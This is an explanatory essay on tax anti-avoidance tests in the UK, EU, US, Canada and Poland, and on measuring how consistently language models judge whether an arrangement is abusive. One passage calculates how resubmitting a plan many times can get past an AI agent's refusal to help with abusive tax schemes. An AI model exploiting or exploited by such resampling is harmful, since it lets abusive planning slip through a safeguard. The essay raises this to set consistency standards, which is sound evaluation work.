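# Consistency of language model judgments of whether an arrangement is abusive or artificial

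## The legal tests for abusive and artificial arrangements

In tax law, an arrangement is a planned set of transactions or steps that someone enters into for a legal or tax result. Most arrangements that save tax are unremarkable. For example, a hairdresser might open a salon through a company instead of as a sole trader, partly to pay less tax. Other arrangements meet every condition of a tax relief that the legislature plainly meant for someone else, and many countries let the authorities refuse the relief anyway. A law that allows this across the tax system is called a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), or in the UK a general anti-abuse rule. It applies to "abusive" arrangements, meaning those that count as unacceptable tax planning under the country's own test. A related term, "artificial", describes an arrangement with little or no real economic content apart from its tax result.

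Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can apply these tests to a description of the facts and return a verdict in seconds. The consistency of those verdicts matters because some people propose that AI agents should decline to help with abusive arrangements, even where each step is lawful on a literal reading. A tax adviser using such an agent needs to know which plans it will refuse. If the agent refuses a plan but accepts it when the adviser submits it again, the refusal does not prevent the arrangement.

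The idea that someone can satisfy a rule and still lose its benefit is fairly modern in Britain. In a 1935 case about the Duke of Westminster, Lord Tomlin held that every man may order his affairs to pay less tax, however little the tax authorities appreciate his ingenuity. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, quotes the passage in its *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) as an example of the approach that Parliament has since rejected. American judges accepted this idea earlier, through case law. *Economic Substance Doctrine*, by the Senate Finance Committee, describes several doctrines under which courts deny tax benefits even though the transaction may satisfy a provision's literal requirements.

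A judge first applies the ordinary rules to find the tax result, then compares that result, and the route the taxpayer took to it, with the purpose of the rules and with economic reality. If the arrangement fails this comparison, the tax authority removes the advantage. In the UK it does so by making a "just and reasonable" adjustment, which usually means taxing the transaction that someone with the same commercial aim would most likely have carried out. Entering into an abusive arrangement is not in itself a crime, but since 2016 it can lead to a penalty in the UK.

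### Four tests

The UK test is in section 207 of the *Finance Act 2013*. The EU has two tests. The older comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Cadbury Schweppes v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (2006), which concerned a British group with a lightly taxed subsidiary in Dublin. The newer is Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive. In the United States, Congress codified the courts' economic substance doctrine in section 7701(o) of the tax code. Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule in section 245 of its Income Tax Act since the 1980s, and tightened it for transactions from 1 January 2024.

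| Test | Tax purpose | What makes the arrangement abusive or artificial |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 207 | A tax advantage is the main purpose or one of the main purposes | It "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions |
| EU, *Cadbury Schweppes* | The aim is to escape the national tax normally payable | It is "wholly artificial": no actual establishment, no genuine economic activity |
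| EU, Article 6 | A main purpose is a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law | It is "not genuine": it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality |
| US, section 7701(o) | The taxpayer has no substantial purpose apart from federal income tax | The taxpayer's economic position does not change meaningfully apart from that tax (either failing is enough) |
| Canada, section 245 | One of the main purposes is a tax benefit | It misuses the provisions or abuses the Act as a whole; a significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate this |

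The tests overlap but differ in emphasis. The *Cadbury Schweppes* test focuses on substance, so a tax motive does not make a subsidiary artificial if it really exists and does business where its owner set it up. The evidence must consist of objective factors that third parties can check. Article 6 also considers the purpose of the tax law, and it can apply to part of an arrangement, since an arrangement is non-genuine only "to the extent that" valid commercial reasons are missing. The Council of the European Union wrote in *Council Directive (EU) 2016/1164* (2016) that such rules fill gaps left by specific provisions, and that taxpayers keep the right to choose the most tax-efficient structure where arrangements are genuine. In the 2025 *Nordcurrent* case, on a related directive about dividends between parent and subsidiary companies, the court required both a non-genuine arrangement and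 an intention to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the directive's purpose. According to NOB's *CFE Opinion Statement on the anti-abuse provision in the Parent Subsidiary Directive*, the court also held that judges must consider changes over time, not only the situation on the day the dividend was paid.

In the United States, section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and judges disagree about what that requires. In *Liberty Global*, a telecommunications group used a four-step transaction to exploit a gap between the effective dates of two provisions in the 2017 tax reform. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the company conceded that it failed both parts of the test and argued instead that the doctrine was not relevant. A divided appeals court ruled against it in April 2026, holding that the doctrine was relevant because the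 company sought a benefit that Congress had not intended. Five months earlier, the Tax Court had unanimously held in *Patel* that relevance is a separate inquiry. The appeals court declined to rehear the case in August, and Judge Eid objected in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026) that the majority's reading gives taxpayers too little clarity. The blog post *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), from Federal Tax Procedure, calls the steps farcical and the majority correct. A prompt that asks a model to "apply economic substance" without choosing between these readings doesn't specify how to decide whether the doctrine is relevant.

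Before Canada's 2024 amendments, a transaction fell outside the general anti-avoidance rule if the taxpayer had undertaken it primarily for genuine non-tax purposes. Now the rule can apply if a tax benefit was one of the main purposes. The amendments also added economic substance as a factor in deciding whether a transaction is abusive. A lack of substance may be established if, for example, the taxpayer's opportunity for profit and risk of loss stay much the same, or the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected non-tax return. A significant lack of substance tends to indicate abuse but does not settle the matter, so a judge must still work out the purpose of the provisions.

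### The UK test applied to a gold bullion scheme

In 2017 HMRC referred a reward scheme to the GAAR Advisory Panel, a group of independent experts whose opinion HMRC must normally obtain before it can finally apply the rule. The facts come from the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice* (2017). A company wanted to give its two directors, Mr X and Mrs Y, who between them owned it, about £150,000 each. It sought a way to do so without the reward counting as pay for tax purposes. The scheme had four steps:

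1. The company funded a purchase of gold for the directors.
2. The directors immediately sold the gold.
3. The directors paid the gold supplier what the company owed, and the company credited their loan accounts, which record what a company owes its directors.
4. The directors took on a long-term obligation to pay an employee benefit trust at least the purchase price of the gold, plus indexation.

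At the end, the company was about £300,000 poorer, the directors had that money to use, and they owed a similar sum to a trust from which they might benefit. The company argued that no income tax was due and that it could deduct the cost immediately. Its income tax argument relied on a detailed relief in the "disguised remuneration" rules of 2011, which Parliament had passed to tax rewards that reach employees through third parties. The relief reduces the charge in certain cases where an employee gives something in return for an asset. One branch of the relief excludes transactions connected with tax avoidance, but the branch the directors used does not.

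The first step under section 207 is to decide whether the arrangement is a "tax arrangement", meaning that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of its main purposes. The law required the panel to assume that it was. A court would have to decide, and here it would readily find that it was. The phrase "one of the main purposes" can still be hard to apply. HMRC gives the example of a company that merely changes its accounting date to take advantage of transitional rules, which might count as a tax arrangement in the right context.

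Identifying the purpose of the tax provisions is the next step, and the first to require serious judgment, because somebody has to choose how broadly to state the policy. The panel read the 2011 rules as taxing the sum an employee receives, even if the employee must later repay it, and concluded that untaxed access to £300,000 contradicted that policy. An advocate for the company could state the policy more narrowly, arguing that Parliament taxed rewards through third parties except where an employee gave consideration for an asset, and that it attached an anti-avoidance condition to only one of that exception's two branches. The panel had no published explanation for the difference, but it thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament had anticipated a tax charge of zero.

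The panel also needed a comparison to test the results against the policy. It chose a company that pays money into an employee benefit trust, which then lends the money to the directors. That transaction would have produced an income tax charge, and the company could not have taken its deduction until the charge arose. A different comparison, such as a plain cash bonus, would have made the directors' debt to the trust look more important, because a bonus does not have to be repaid.

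The panel then looked for "contrived or abnormal steps". It considered gold an abnormal way to pay employees, and selling the gold immediately even more abnormal, because paying cash would have left everyone in much the same position without the fees. It thought setting up an employee benefit trust was normal, but that having the employees take over the company's obligation to fund the trust was not. The statute doesn't define what is normal, so the panel relied on its knowledge of how employers behave and on a similar example in HMRC's guidance involving platinum sponge.

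Another factor under section 207 is whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The missing exclusion was the obvious candidate. Calling it a shortcoming assumes that Parliament would have closed the gap had it noticed, so this factor depends on the earlier finding about purpose. Someone who took the narrow view of the policy would probably find no shortcoming either.

The statute also lists results that may indicate abuse if Parliament did not anticipate them: taxable income well below economic income, tax losses well above economic losses, and a claim for repayment of tax that nobody has paid. Following an established practice that HMRC had accepted is a sign that an arrangement is not abusive. In the gold case, the panel gave the economic indicators little weight because the disguised remuneration rules themselves depart from economic reality. Both sides agreed that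 no established practice was relevant.

Parliament assigned no weights to these factors. The panel's three members easily reached a unanimous decision because the three main factors all pointed "unambiguously" in one direction. They set aside two disputed facts, whether the directors' obligation was on commercial terms and whether they meant to honour it, because neither affected the outcome. In a closer case, two careful readers could agree on every factor but weigh them differently and reach different conclusions.

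The panel had to decide whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, which HMRC calls a single reasonableness test. A court applies the double reasonableness test and decides whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if a reasonable person could take the other view. HMRC has the burden of proof. The panel's opinion that the arrangement was not reasonable is therefore strong evidence of abuse, but it does not settle whether the arrangement is abusive under the statute. A researcher who scores a model's section 207 verdicts against panel opinions is comparing answers to two slightly different questions.

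### Whether a scheme works, whether it is abusive, and how plainly

Accountancy Age's *HMRC invokes GAAR to clamp down on gold bullion tax avoidance schemes* (2017) quotes an HMRC spokesperson who welcomed the panel's opinion and added that such schemes "don't work". The panel gave an opinion only on reasonableness, which is a separate question from whether a scheme works. A scheme works technically if the ordinary tax rules, without the anti-abuse rule, give the result its users want. If the gold scheme failed that test, because the reward was simply pay or because the directors did not meet the conditions of the relief, the anti-abuse rule had no advantage to remove. In practice HMRC argues in the alternative that a scheme fails under the ordinary rules and that it is abusive.

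Whether an arrangement works under tax law is a separate question from whether it is abusive. Putting savings into a tax-free account works and is not abusive, but a claim for an ordinary relief that misses a condition by accident is not abusive either, even though it fails. So a model's answer that "the scheme fails because the relief does not apply" may be right about tax law without addressing whether the scheme is abusive. Contrived steps do not always make an arrangement abusive. HMRC accepts that a taxpayer may need odd-looking steps to avoid a "bear trap", a charge on more than the real economic gain, and it would not generally treat those steps as abusive.

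An egregiousness threshold limits the law to plainly abusive arrangements. Section 207 does not use the word "egregious", but the double reasonableness test has much the same effect. HMRC describes a low bar for counting as a tax arrangement and a much higher one for counting as abusive. It acknowledges a middle group of arrangements that it considers unacceptable, and may attack under other rules, but that are not abusive. Prediction is hardest for this group. *The key difficulty is applying the GAAR*, in Tax Journal, reported from HMRC's original guidance that the main problem lies with cases that are not clearly on either side.

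Under the double test, an arrangement is not abusive if reasonable people disagree about it. HMRC does not count every view as reasonable. It excludes the view that all taxation is theft, and also the much more common view that exploiting bad drafting is fair play because drafting is the government's job. A split among a language model's answers is therefore evidence that an arrangement is not abusive only if each side rests on a reasonable view, and some of the answers may just be errors.

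### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which fix the result in advance, from standards, which require a judgment when a case arises. A speed limit is a rule, whereas a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. The relief in the gold scheme was a rule with numbered conditions that a taxpayer could satisfy one by one. Section 207 and the other tests in the table are standards.

Rules are easier to predict than standards, which also makes them easier to get round. The directors could design their transactions so precisely because the conditions were precise. A standard makes such planning less rewarding but leaves honest planners less sure where they stand. Legislators try to recover some certainty with lists of indicators and worked examples. Some tax provisions also let a taxpayer obtain a clearance, which is HMRC's agreement in advance, but the UK anti-abuse rule has no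 clearance system of its own. A planner with a borderline arrangement therefore has to predict whether it will be judged abusive. An old objection to general anti-avoidance rules is that this uncertainty is incompatible with the rule of law.

HMRC also revises the guidance on its standard. Its *Tax avoidance* page lists a July 2021 edition of the parts that explain the test and a September 2020 edition of the worked examples. The page also keeps earlier versions for older arrangements. Anyone putting a case to a model should therefore specify the country, the date of the arrangement and the edition of the guidance.

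### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model receives a prompt, which consists of the question and any accompanying instructions and documents. It then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The same prompt can produce different answers when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling.

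A setting called temperature controls how far sampling favours the likeliest tokens. The model first gives each token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*. With temperature *T*, the probability of that token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*).

Suppose a model can return only two verdicts, and at temperature 1 it returns "abusive" with a probability of 70% and "not abusive" with 30%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at temperature 2 about 60 to 40. Close to zero, the model returns "abusive" almost every time. Because the underlying scores are the same at every temperature, a low temperature only makes a weak preference look strong. A small change to the prompt that pushed "abusive" just below 50% would then reverse nearly every answer.

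Current models usually write some reasoning before giving a verdict, and they also sample that reasoning token by token. In the gold case, one run might compare the scheme with a loan from a trust and another with a cash bonus. Each choice becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the rest of its answer. Two runs are therefore likely to diverge at the points where a human judge has discretion.

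A verdict can vary in four ways. The simplest is that a model gives different verdicts when it receives the same prompt more than once. Repeat stability is the share of these repeated queries that return the model's most common verdict. Unwanted variation between verdicts on the same case is called noise, whether the verdicts come from people or machines.

A model's verdict can also change with the wording of the question. "Is this arrangement abusive under section 207?" and "Does this arrangement meet the section 207 definition of abusive?" mean the same thing, and a model has rewording robustness if it answers them alike. "Is this arrangement reasonable?" is not an equivalent rewording, because it replaces the double reasonableness test with a single one, so a different answer might be correct.

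A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by something legally irrelevant. The prompt might describe the two directors as a struggling couple or as wealthy repeat avoiders, or put the company's arguments before HMRC's, while every fact that bears on section 207 stays the same. The verdict can also depend on which model the user asks. Cross-model agreement is how often different models give the same verdict on the same case, and it can be low even if each model gives the same verdict a hundred times in a row.

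## How much predictability the law requires and how much judges deliver

Suppose a language model calls the same arrangement abusive in 90 out of 100 runs. Whether that is consistent enough depends on how predictable the law requires people applying such a test to be, and on how predictable they are in practice.

### The rule-of-law objection

Lawyers who object to general anti-avoidance rules have two complaints, one about the taxpayer's position and one about the official's. The first is that the taxpayer lacks notice. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for a working legal system, including that laws be clear and that officials apply them as announced. Joseph Raz, in a 1977 essay on the rule of law, traced similar requirements to the single idea that law must be able to guide the people subject to it. The law has not guided a shop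 owner who checks and meets every condition of a tax relief and then learns that the result is "abusive".

Kuźniacki (2018) argues in *Constitutional Issues Arising from the Principal Purpose Test* that a loosely worded anti-abuse rule also gives officials a power that belongs to the legislature. The rule he examines, the principal purpose test, stood to enter more than 1,100 tax treaties. It denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty. Kuźniacki starts from the principle that only a legislature may impose taxes. If the wording is so loose that the tax authority can decide case by case who pays, then the authority is imposing the tax and performs what he calls a quasi-legislative function.

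Kuźniacki gives the example of a company that sets up abroad for two equally important reasons, a promising market and a treaty benefit. The company may lose the benefit because obtaining it was one of its two principal purposes. Meeting the treaty's more specific conditions does not protect it, since the general test overrides them. Kuźniacki suspects that the drafters wanted the vagueness as a deterrent. He also concedes that no legislation can be perfectly certain, and that loose wording is the biggest advantage of such rules because it lets them cover many kinds of schemes.

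The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *GAAR Submission May 3* (2023) made the complaint about notice more practical. It objected that nobody could tell which decided cases would have come out differently under the amendments that Canada later adopted, and it warned of a "highly discretionary smell test". The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in a narrow rule, but its question is worth asking about any vague provision. If experienced lawyers cannot tell which old cases a new wording would reverse, they can hardly advise a client on a new case.

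A tax authority could resolve the complaint about notice without weakening the complaint about lawmaking. Suppose it used a model with perfectly stable verdicts and let every taxpayer query it beforehand. Taxpayers would have notice, but whoever trained the model or wrote its instructions would now be deciding what counts as abuse.

### The Polish judgment of 2004

The objection succeeded in Poland. According to Kuźniacki, the Polish rule was the only general anti-avoidance rule in the world that anyone had successfully challenged as unconstitutional. The official English summary of the Constitutional Tribunal's *Judgment of 11th May 2004, K 4/03* (2004) sets out the reasoning.

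Article 24b § 1 of Poland's Tax Ordinance Act had been in force for less than a year and a half. It required the tax authorities to disregard the tax effects of a transaction if they could show that nobody should have expected significant benefits from it other than tax benefits, such as a smaller liability or a larger refund. The Commissioner for Citizens' Rights and the President of the Supreme Administrative Court jointly challenged it, arguing that it let officials allege "tax law evasion" against any lawful transaction that reduced tax.

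The Tribunal accepted that a legislature may enact a general rule against tax avoidance. It also held that citizens have no duty to pay the maximum tax, and that avoiding tax by lawful transactions is fundamentally different from evading it. Article 24b attached bad consequences to transactions that remained lawful, so the state had to describe those transactions precisely. The Tribunal said precision is especially important in tax law and criminal law.

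It objected to three phrases: "one could not have expected", "other significant benefits" and "benefits stemming from the reduction of tax liability". Suppose a couple move their bakery into a company, which saves tax and also protects their house if the bakery fails. An official would have to decide whether that protection is "significant", and whether to compare it with the tax saved or consider it alone. If the couple never thought about the protection but any accountant would have, the answer also depends on whose expectations count.

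The Tribunal allows a legislature to use ambiguous phrases on three conditions:

1. The phrase must be comprehensible enough that it does not leave an exceedingly broad field for individual interpretation.
2. It must have content that guarantees uniform decisions.
3. Its interpretation must not allow the bodies that apply it to make law illegitimately.

The Tribunal had developed these conditions for provisions that courts apply. It held that they bind the legislature even more strictly when administrative bodies interpret the provisions, as the tax authorities did here. Article 24b § 1 failed the conditions because the Tribunal could not assume that officials and courts would read the phrases uniformly and rigorously, or that the wording would stop them from making law.

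Four judges dissented from this part of the ruling. They argued that vagueness justifies striking down a provision only when ordinary methods of interpretation cannot cure it, and that the case law and scholarship were already uniform enough to leave no doubt about this provision's meaning. They pointed out that an authority had to prove that the taxpayer acted deliberately and solely for a tax benefit, and that courts could review its decision. They also warned that removing the provision could in effect legalise some dishonest schemes. Much of this disagreement is empirical, since the majority doubted that decisions would be uniform and the dissenters thought they already were. Giving the same cases to many officials and counting how often they agree could settle that question.

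The same judgment contains a second, less well-known ruling that is at least as relevant to automated verdicts. The Tribunal struck down a rule in Polish law that made the finance minister's published interpretations of tax law binding on all tax authorities. It agreed that uniform decisions serve taxpayers, but it rejected the rule partly because the constitution gives people a right of appeal. An appeal becomes a formality if the official who hears it must follow the same interpretation as the official who made the decision. An authority that used one model at both stages would have the same problem, however consistent the model was.

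Drozdowski (2024), in *Effectiveness and Constitutional Standards as a Barrier to the Correct Implementation*, criticises the Tribunal's ruling on the anti-avoidance rule. Four years earlier, the Tribunal had applied the same conditions to the Civil Code's ban on abusing one's rights and upheld it, partly because case law had filled in its meaning. Drozdowski sees no good reason why tax law should not be clarified in the same way. Officials and courts normally clarify a vague term by deciding cases under it, and a rule precise enough to satisfy the Tribunal would let planners design arrangements that avoid it.

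Poland then had no general anti-avoidance rule for twelve years. Drozdowski argues that avoidance of direct taxes became widespread, and that the legislature could respond only by amending individual provisions, which made the tax system much more complicated but no more certain. If he is right, removing a vague standard did not even make the law more predictable, though it is hard to know what would have happened if Poland had kept it.

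The legislature introduced a new rule in 2016 and revised it in 2018 to follow the EU directive. The rule covers "artificial" arrangements whose main purpose, or one of whose main purposes, is a tax advantage contrary to the object or purpose of the law. An arrangement is not artificial if a reasonable entity with lawful aims would have adopted it predominantly for justified economic reasons. These phrases are hardly more exact than those the Tribunal rejected. The larger change is procedural. An independent council gives non-binding opinions on individual cases, and taxpayers can apply for a "safeguard opinion" that protects them in advance.

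### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is that the law is full of standards, such as duties to act reasonably or in good faith. People run businesses under these duties, and few of them think the rule of law has broken down. The Polish Tribunal would answer that tax is different because the state takes money from someone who has broken no law. That is a reason to demand more precision from an anti-avoidance rule than from a contract clause, but it doesn't show that an anti-avoidance rule can't be precise enough.

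Some writers go further and deny that people who plan abusive arrangements deserve certainty. Drozdowski quotes the tax scholar Judith Freedman, who wrote that legal certainty "should not be the overriding aim". He interprets the EU court's 2019 judgments on Danish withholding taxes similarly, since they required national authorities to refuse benefits claimed abusively even where the country had enacted no rule against abuse. On his reading, legal certainty protects taxpayers less as they approach the boundary of abuse. This argument works well against the designers of the gold scheme but is less convincing for the couple with the bakery, who may not know they are near that boundary.

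An egregiousness threshold is meant to help taxpayers who do ordinary planning. The study group whose 2011 report led to the UK rule recommended one that was "narrowly focused" on abusive schemes, as HMRC (2020) recounts. Suppose that every arrangement has some true degree of abusiveness *a*, that each judge perceives it with a personal error *e*, and that a judge rejects the arrangement when *a* + *e* exceeds a threshold *t*. Judges will disagree about arrangements whose *a* is close to *t*. Raising *t* moves the zone of disagreement away from ordinary planning, which is common, and towards contrived schemes, which are rarer, but it doesn't reduce the judges' errors. Fewer taxpayers are then in doubt, and those who are have mostly chosen contrived schemes.

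Advance rulings offer certainty to taxpayers who request them. They do little about the concern over lawmaking, because the authority that issues them also interprets the test, and they can create a body of law that outsiders never see. In Canada, a committee of officials from the revenue agency and two government departments reviews every file where the anti-avoidance rule might apply, including requests for advance rulings. The committee is meant to keep decisions consistent, but the agency long kept its proceedings private. Canadian Accountant's *Tax Court orders CRA to release GAAR committee reports* describes a case in which a judge ordered the agency to hand over reports about taxpayers in similar situations. Even if the committee is perfectly consistent, taxpayers cannot predict how it will treat them without seeing how it treated others.

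### The record of Canadian judges

Canadian judges have been deciding whether arrangements are abusive under the general anti-avoidance rule since the 1990s. International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule* reports the revenue agency's own count, in which the government won 28 of 54 litigated cases over roughly the first quarter-century. The law firm BLG's *GAAR Two Years Later* (2024) counts almost 500 decisions that have considered the rule in some way and also puts the government's share of wins at about half.

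An even split of wins in court is weak evidence that judgments are unpredictable. Litigation is expensive, so when both sides can foresee the result, they tend to settle or never go to court. The cases that reach a judge are therefore disproportionately the doubtful ones, and wins could divide evenly even if advisers could confidently predict how the great majority of arrangements would be judged.

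The split has also changed over time. Osler's 2019 talk *Current assessing trends* reported that taxpayers had won about 54 or 55% of cases until the 2018 appeal decision in *Oxford Properties*. After that decision, the agency won 63% at the Tax Court and 86% at the Federal Court of Appeal. The later figures cover such a short period that they must rest on a handful of cases (six wins out of seven make 86%). Still, an adviser who relied on the older pattern in 2019 might have been badly wrong.

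The verdict may also depend on the judge. *GAAR in Action* (Li and Hwong, 2013) examined every case that the Tax Court of Canada decided under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule from 1997 to 2009, and the judges' personal and professional attributes. A pattern seemed to be emerging in the decisions, though considerable uncertainty remained. The study also found signs of a "judicial smell test". Decisions appeared to vary with the judge's gender, experience on the Tax Court, career before appointment and regional ties.

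They call these findings tentative because their data sets were very small. Each trial also has only one judge and can't be rerun with another, so more data of the same kind would not show whether a judge who often rules for taxpayers tends to favour them or was assigned taxpayers with stronger cases. Researchers can easily make this comparison with language models by giving the same file to as many models as they like.

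*GAAR in Action* (Hwong and Li, 2020), a later study of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, used a classification by the tax scholar Tim Edgar, who divided avoidance into the creation, trading and substitution of tax attributes. Substitution roughly means replacing a heavily taxed transaction with a lightly taxed one that has much the same effect. The gold scheme, which replaced salary with an arrangement involving bullion, seems to belong here. The study found modest support for Edgar's claim that judges have limited competence to identify avoidance in substitution cases. That makes sense, because the judge must decide which transaction to compare with the real one, and the statute rarely settles this. The study also found some support for adding an economic substance test to the Canadian rule, as Parliament has since done. A witness before the House of Commons finance committee called the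 rule "notoriously difficult to apply" and thought it too early to know whether the amendments would change how judges decide cases (openparliament.ca).

Votes at the Supreme Court of Canada give a rough measure of how often judges agree, because several judges decide each case on the same facts. The court has ruled on the anti-avoidance rule six times. The last column of the table gives the chance that two judges picked at random from the bench voted for the same outcome.

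| Case | Winner | Vote | Chance that two judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canada Trustco* (2005) | Taxpayer | Unanimous | 100% |
| *Mathew* (2005) | Government | Unanimous | 100% |
| *Lipson* (2009) | Government | 4–3 | 43% |
| *Copthorne* (2011) | Government | Unanimous | 100% |
| *Alta Energy* (2021) | Taxpayer | 6–3 | 50% |
| *Deans Knight* (2023) | Government | 7–1 | 75% |

The average is 78%. In *Lipson*, a married couple arranged a share sale and two loans so that they could deduct the interest on what was in substance their home mortgage. Four judges found abuse and two did not. The seventh, Justice Rothstein, thought that a more specific anti-avoidance provision governed the case and that the government could not rely on the general one. Two years later he wrote the unanimous judgment in *Copthorne*, which rejected moral disapproval as a ground for finding abuse. International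 Tax Review's *Is Canada’s GAAR still an enigma after Copthorne?* concluded that taxpayers did not get the clarity they had hoped for, and that the analysis seems inherently to invite a smell test.

The 78% figure comes from only six cases. Only the hardest disputes get that far, which lowers agreement, but the judges discuss each case before they vote, which probably raises it. Still, the figure shows that expert judges often disagree about abuse, even with full argument, ample time and the same papers.

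Similarly worded rules can also be applied differently in different countries. Jinyan Li found this when comparing the Canadian rule with the Chinese one in *Tax Transplants and Local Culture*, and attributed most of the difference to legal institutions and attitudes towards avoidance. A model trained on legal writing from many countries might therefore read the right statute but apply it as another country would.

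### The UK panel's record

The published opinions of the UK's GAAR Advisory Panel look far more predictable. In *Dirty dozen*, Drysdale (2019) reviewed the first twelve and found that the members had unanimously agreed each time that the arrangement was not a reasonable course of action. In *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer’s Favour*, Stein (2022) counted twenty opinions for HMRC before the first for a taxpayer, which came in 2022.

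The panel then went back to finding for HMRC. In 2024 it found against two employee reward schemes, one in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 7 August 2024* (2024) and the other in the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Redacted and sub-panel approved version of Opinion Notice* (2024). HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) concerns an inheritance tax scheme that used shares and an employee trust, and HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns a pay scheme whose enablers HMRC wanted to penalise. That makes at least 24 published opinions for HMRC and one for a taxpayer. The count is incomplete because HMRC publishes only the opinions it can anonymise.

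A record of 24 to 1 is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict the test, because HMRC chooses the cases. Under HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2018), the panel gives opinions on arrangements that HMRC refers to it. A taxpayer with a borderline plan cannot ask for one. HMRC has an incentive to refer cases it expects to win, and it has referred many of the same kind. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that at least 80% of the first 19 opinions concerned contrived employment schemes, and argued that advisers learn little from an opinion that largely repeats the last. The panel's first chair had expected questions about stamp duty land tax, but none had appeared by 2022.

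The unanimity is also less impressive than it looks. Three members consider each case together and may write separately if they cannot agree, so a joint opinion is closer to one verdict than to three independent ones. The members may also hear from only one side. In the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Report of the opinion Company C*, one of the notices from July 2026, they had extensive written material from HMRC and apparently no representations from the other side.

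Similar cases have been treated alike within one narrow field, marketed tax schemes. Once the panel has given an opinion on a scheme, HMRC can apply that opinion to other people who used an equivalent one. Tax Adviser reports that HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices on this basis by 2021. The outcome was highly predictable for someone who had bought one of those schemes.

The single opinion for a taxpayer shows the limits of this predictability. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022), a company had lent money to M, its director and majority shareholder. Such a company owes a tax charge if the loan is still unpaid some months after its year-end. To avoid the charge, a subsidiary lent M the money to repay the parent. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer* reports that the panel accepted that this was a tax arrangement, but found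 no contrived or abnormal steps and no value escaping income tax. The new loan could also lead to its own charge later.

The panel thought the arrangement potentially exposed a shortfall in the legislation, which did not deal with loans from another company in the group. In the gold case, exploiting a gap had counted against the directors. Here, as the accountants BKL (2022) point out, the panel thought the gap so "big and obvious" that the anti-abuse rule could not be used to fill it. Both conclusions are defensible, because Parliament probably leaves small gaps by accident and should mend large ones itself. But section 207 does not distinguish obvious gaps from obscure ones, and an adviser who had read all twenty earlier opinions would have had little reason to expect the distinction.

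Court judgments would be better evidence, since judges apply the full double reasonableness test, but so far judges seem to have avoided the question. Tax Journal describes an appeal in which the tribunal held that a gold scheme failed under ordinary tax law, so it did not need to consider HMRC's alternative argument that the anti-abuse rule applied. The First-tier Tribunal decision in what appears to be the same dispute mentions that the panel had issued three notices, one to the company and one to each director, which is another reason to be careful when counting opinions. There seems to be no UK judgment available that decides whether an arrangement is abusive under section 207, so researchers cannot compare a model with British judges on this exact test.

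### A standard that can be measured

The objection and the record of human judges suggest four requirements for any person or machine that applies an anti-abuse test. The same case should get the same verdict every time, and similar cases should be treated alike. The person affected should be able to foresee the verdict, and someone should be able to correct it.

If a model returns its most common verdict on a case with probability *p* (its repeat stability), two fresh runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A repeat stability of 90% gives 82% agreement, and 99% gives 98%. The Canadian judges' average agreement of 78% corresponds to a repeat stability of about 87%. That would be a lenient target for a model, because the judges were different people and a single decision-maker should agree with itself more often than with others. The judges' figure also comes from very hard cases. On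 an easier case like the gold scheme, where three experts found that every main factor pointed the same way, a model that changed its answer once in ten runs would be doing badly.

Models must be even more consistent if people can resubmit the same arrangement. If a model refuses an arrangement in 90% of independent runs, someone who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With a 99% refusal rate, the chance is still almost 10%.

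Testing whether a program treats like cases alike takes two kinds of paired cases. In the first kind, the cases differ only in something irrelevant, such as the directors' names, and the verdict should stay the same. In the second, they differ in something legally relevant, and the verdict should be able to change. Both kinds are necessary because a program that always answered "not reasonable" would pass every test of the first kind and match 24 of the panel's 25 published opinions, yet it would not distinguish the gold scheme from M's loan.

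**Foreseeable by the person affected.** A researcher can give tax advisers the facts, the statute and the guidance, and ask them to predict the model's verdict before they see it. Their raw accuracy means little if most verdicts go one way, so it has to be set against the accuracy of always guessing the commonest verdict:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If 60% of the verdicts are "abusive" and the advisers predict 90% correctly, their skill is 0.75. If 96% are "abusive", as in the panel's record, advisers who are right 96% of the time may have no skill. Letting people query the model beforehand would work like a free advance ruling, provided the authority or agent later uses the same model with the same instructions. But a verdict that people can discover only by asking gives them little help in planning the next arrangement.

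The Polish ruling on binding interpretations implies that a second review must be able to reach a different verdict. To test this, a researcher can plant an error in the first verdict, such as a misread date or the wrong country's legal test, and measure how often the reviewer corrects it. The researcher also needs to record how often the reviewer overturns correct verdicts, because a reviewer who accepts every complaint would score perfectly on the planted errors.

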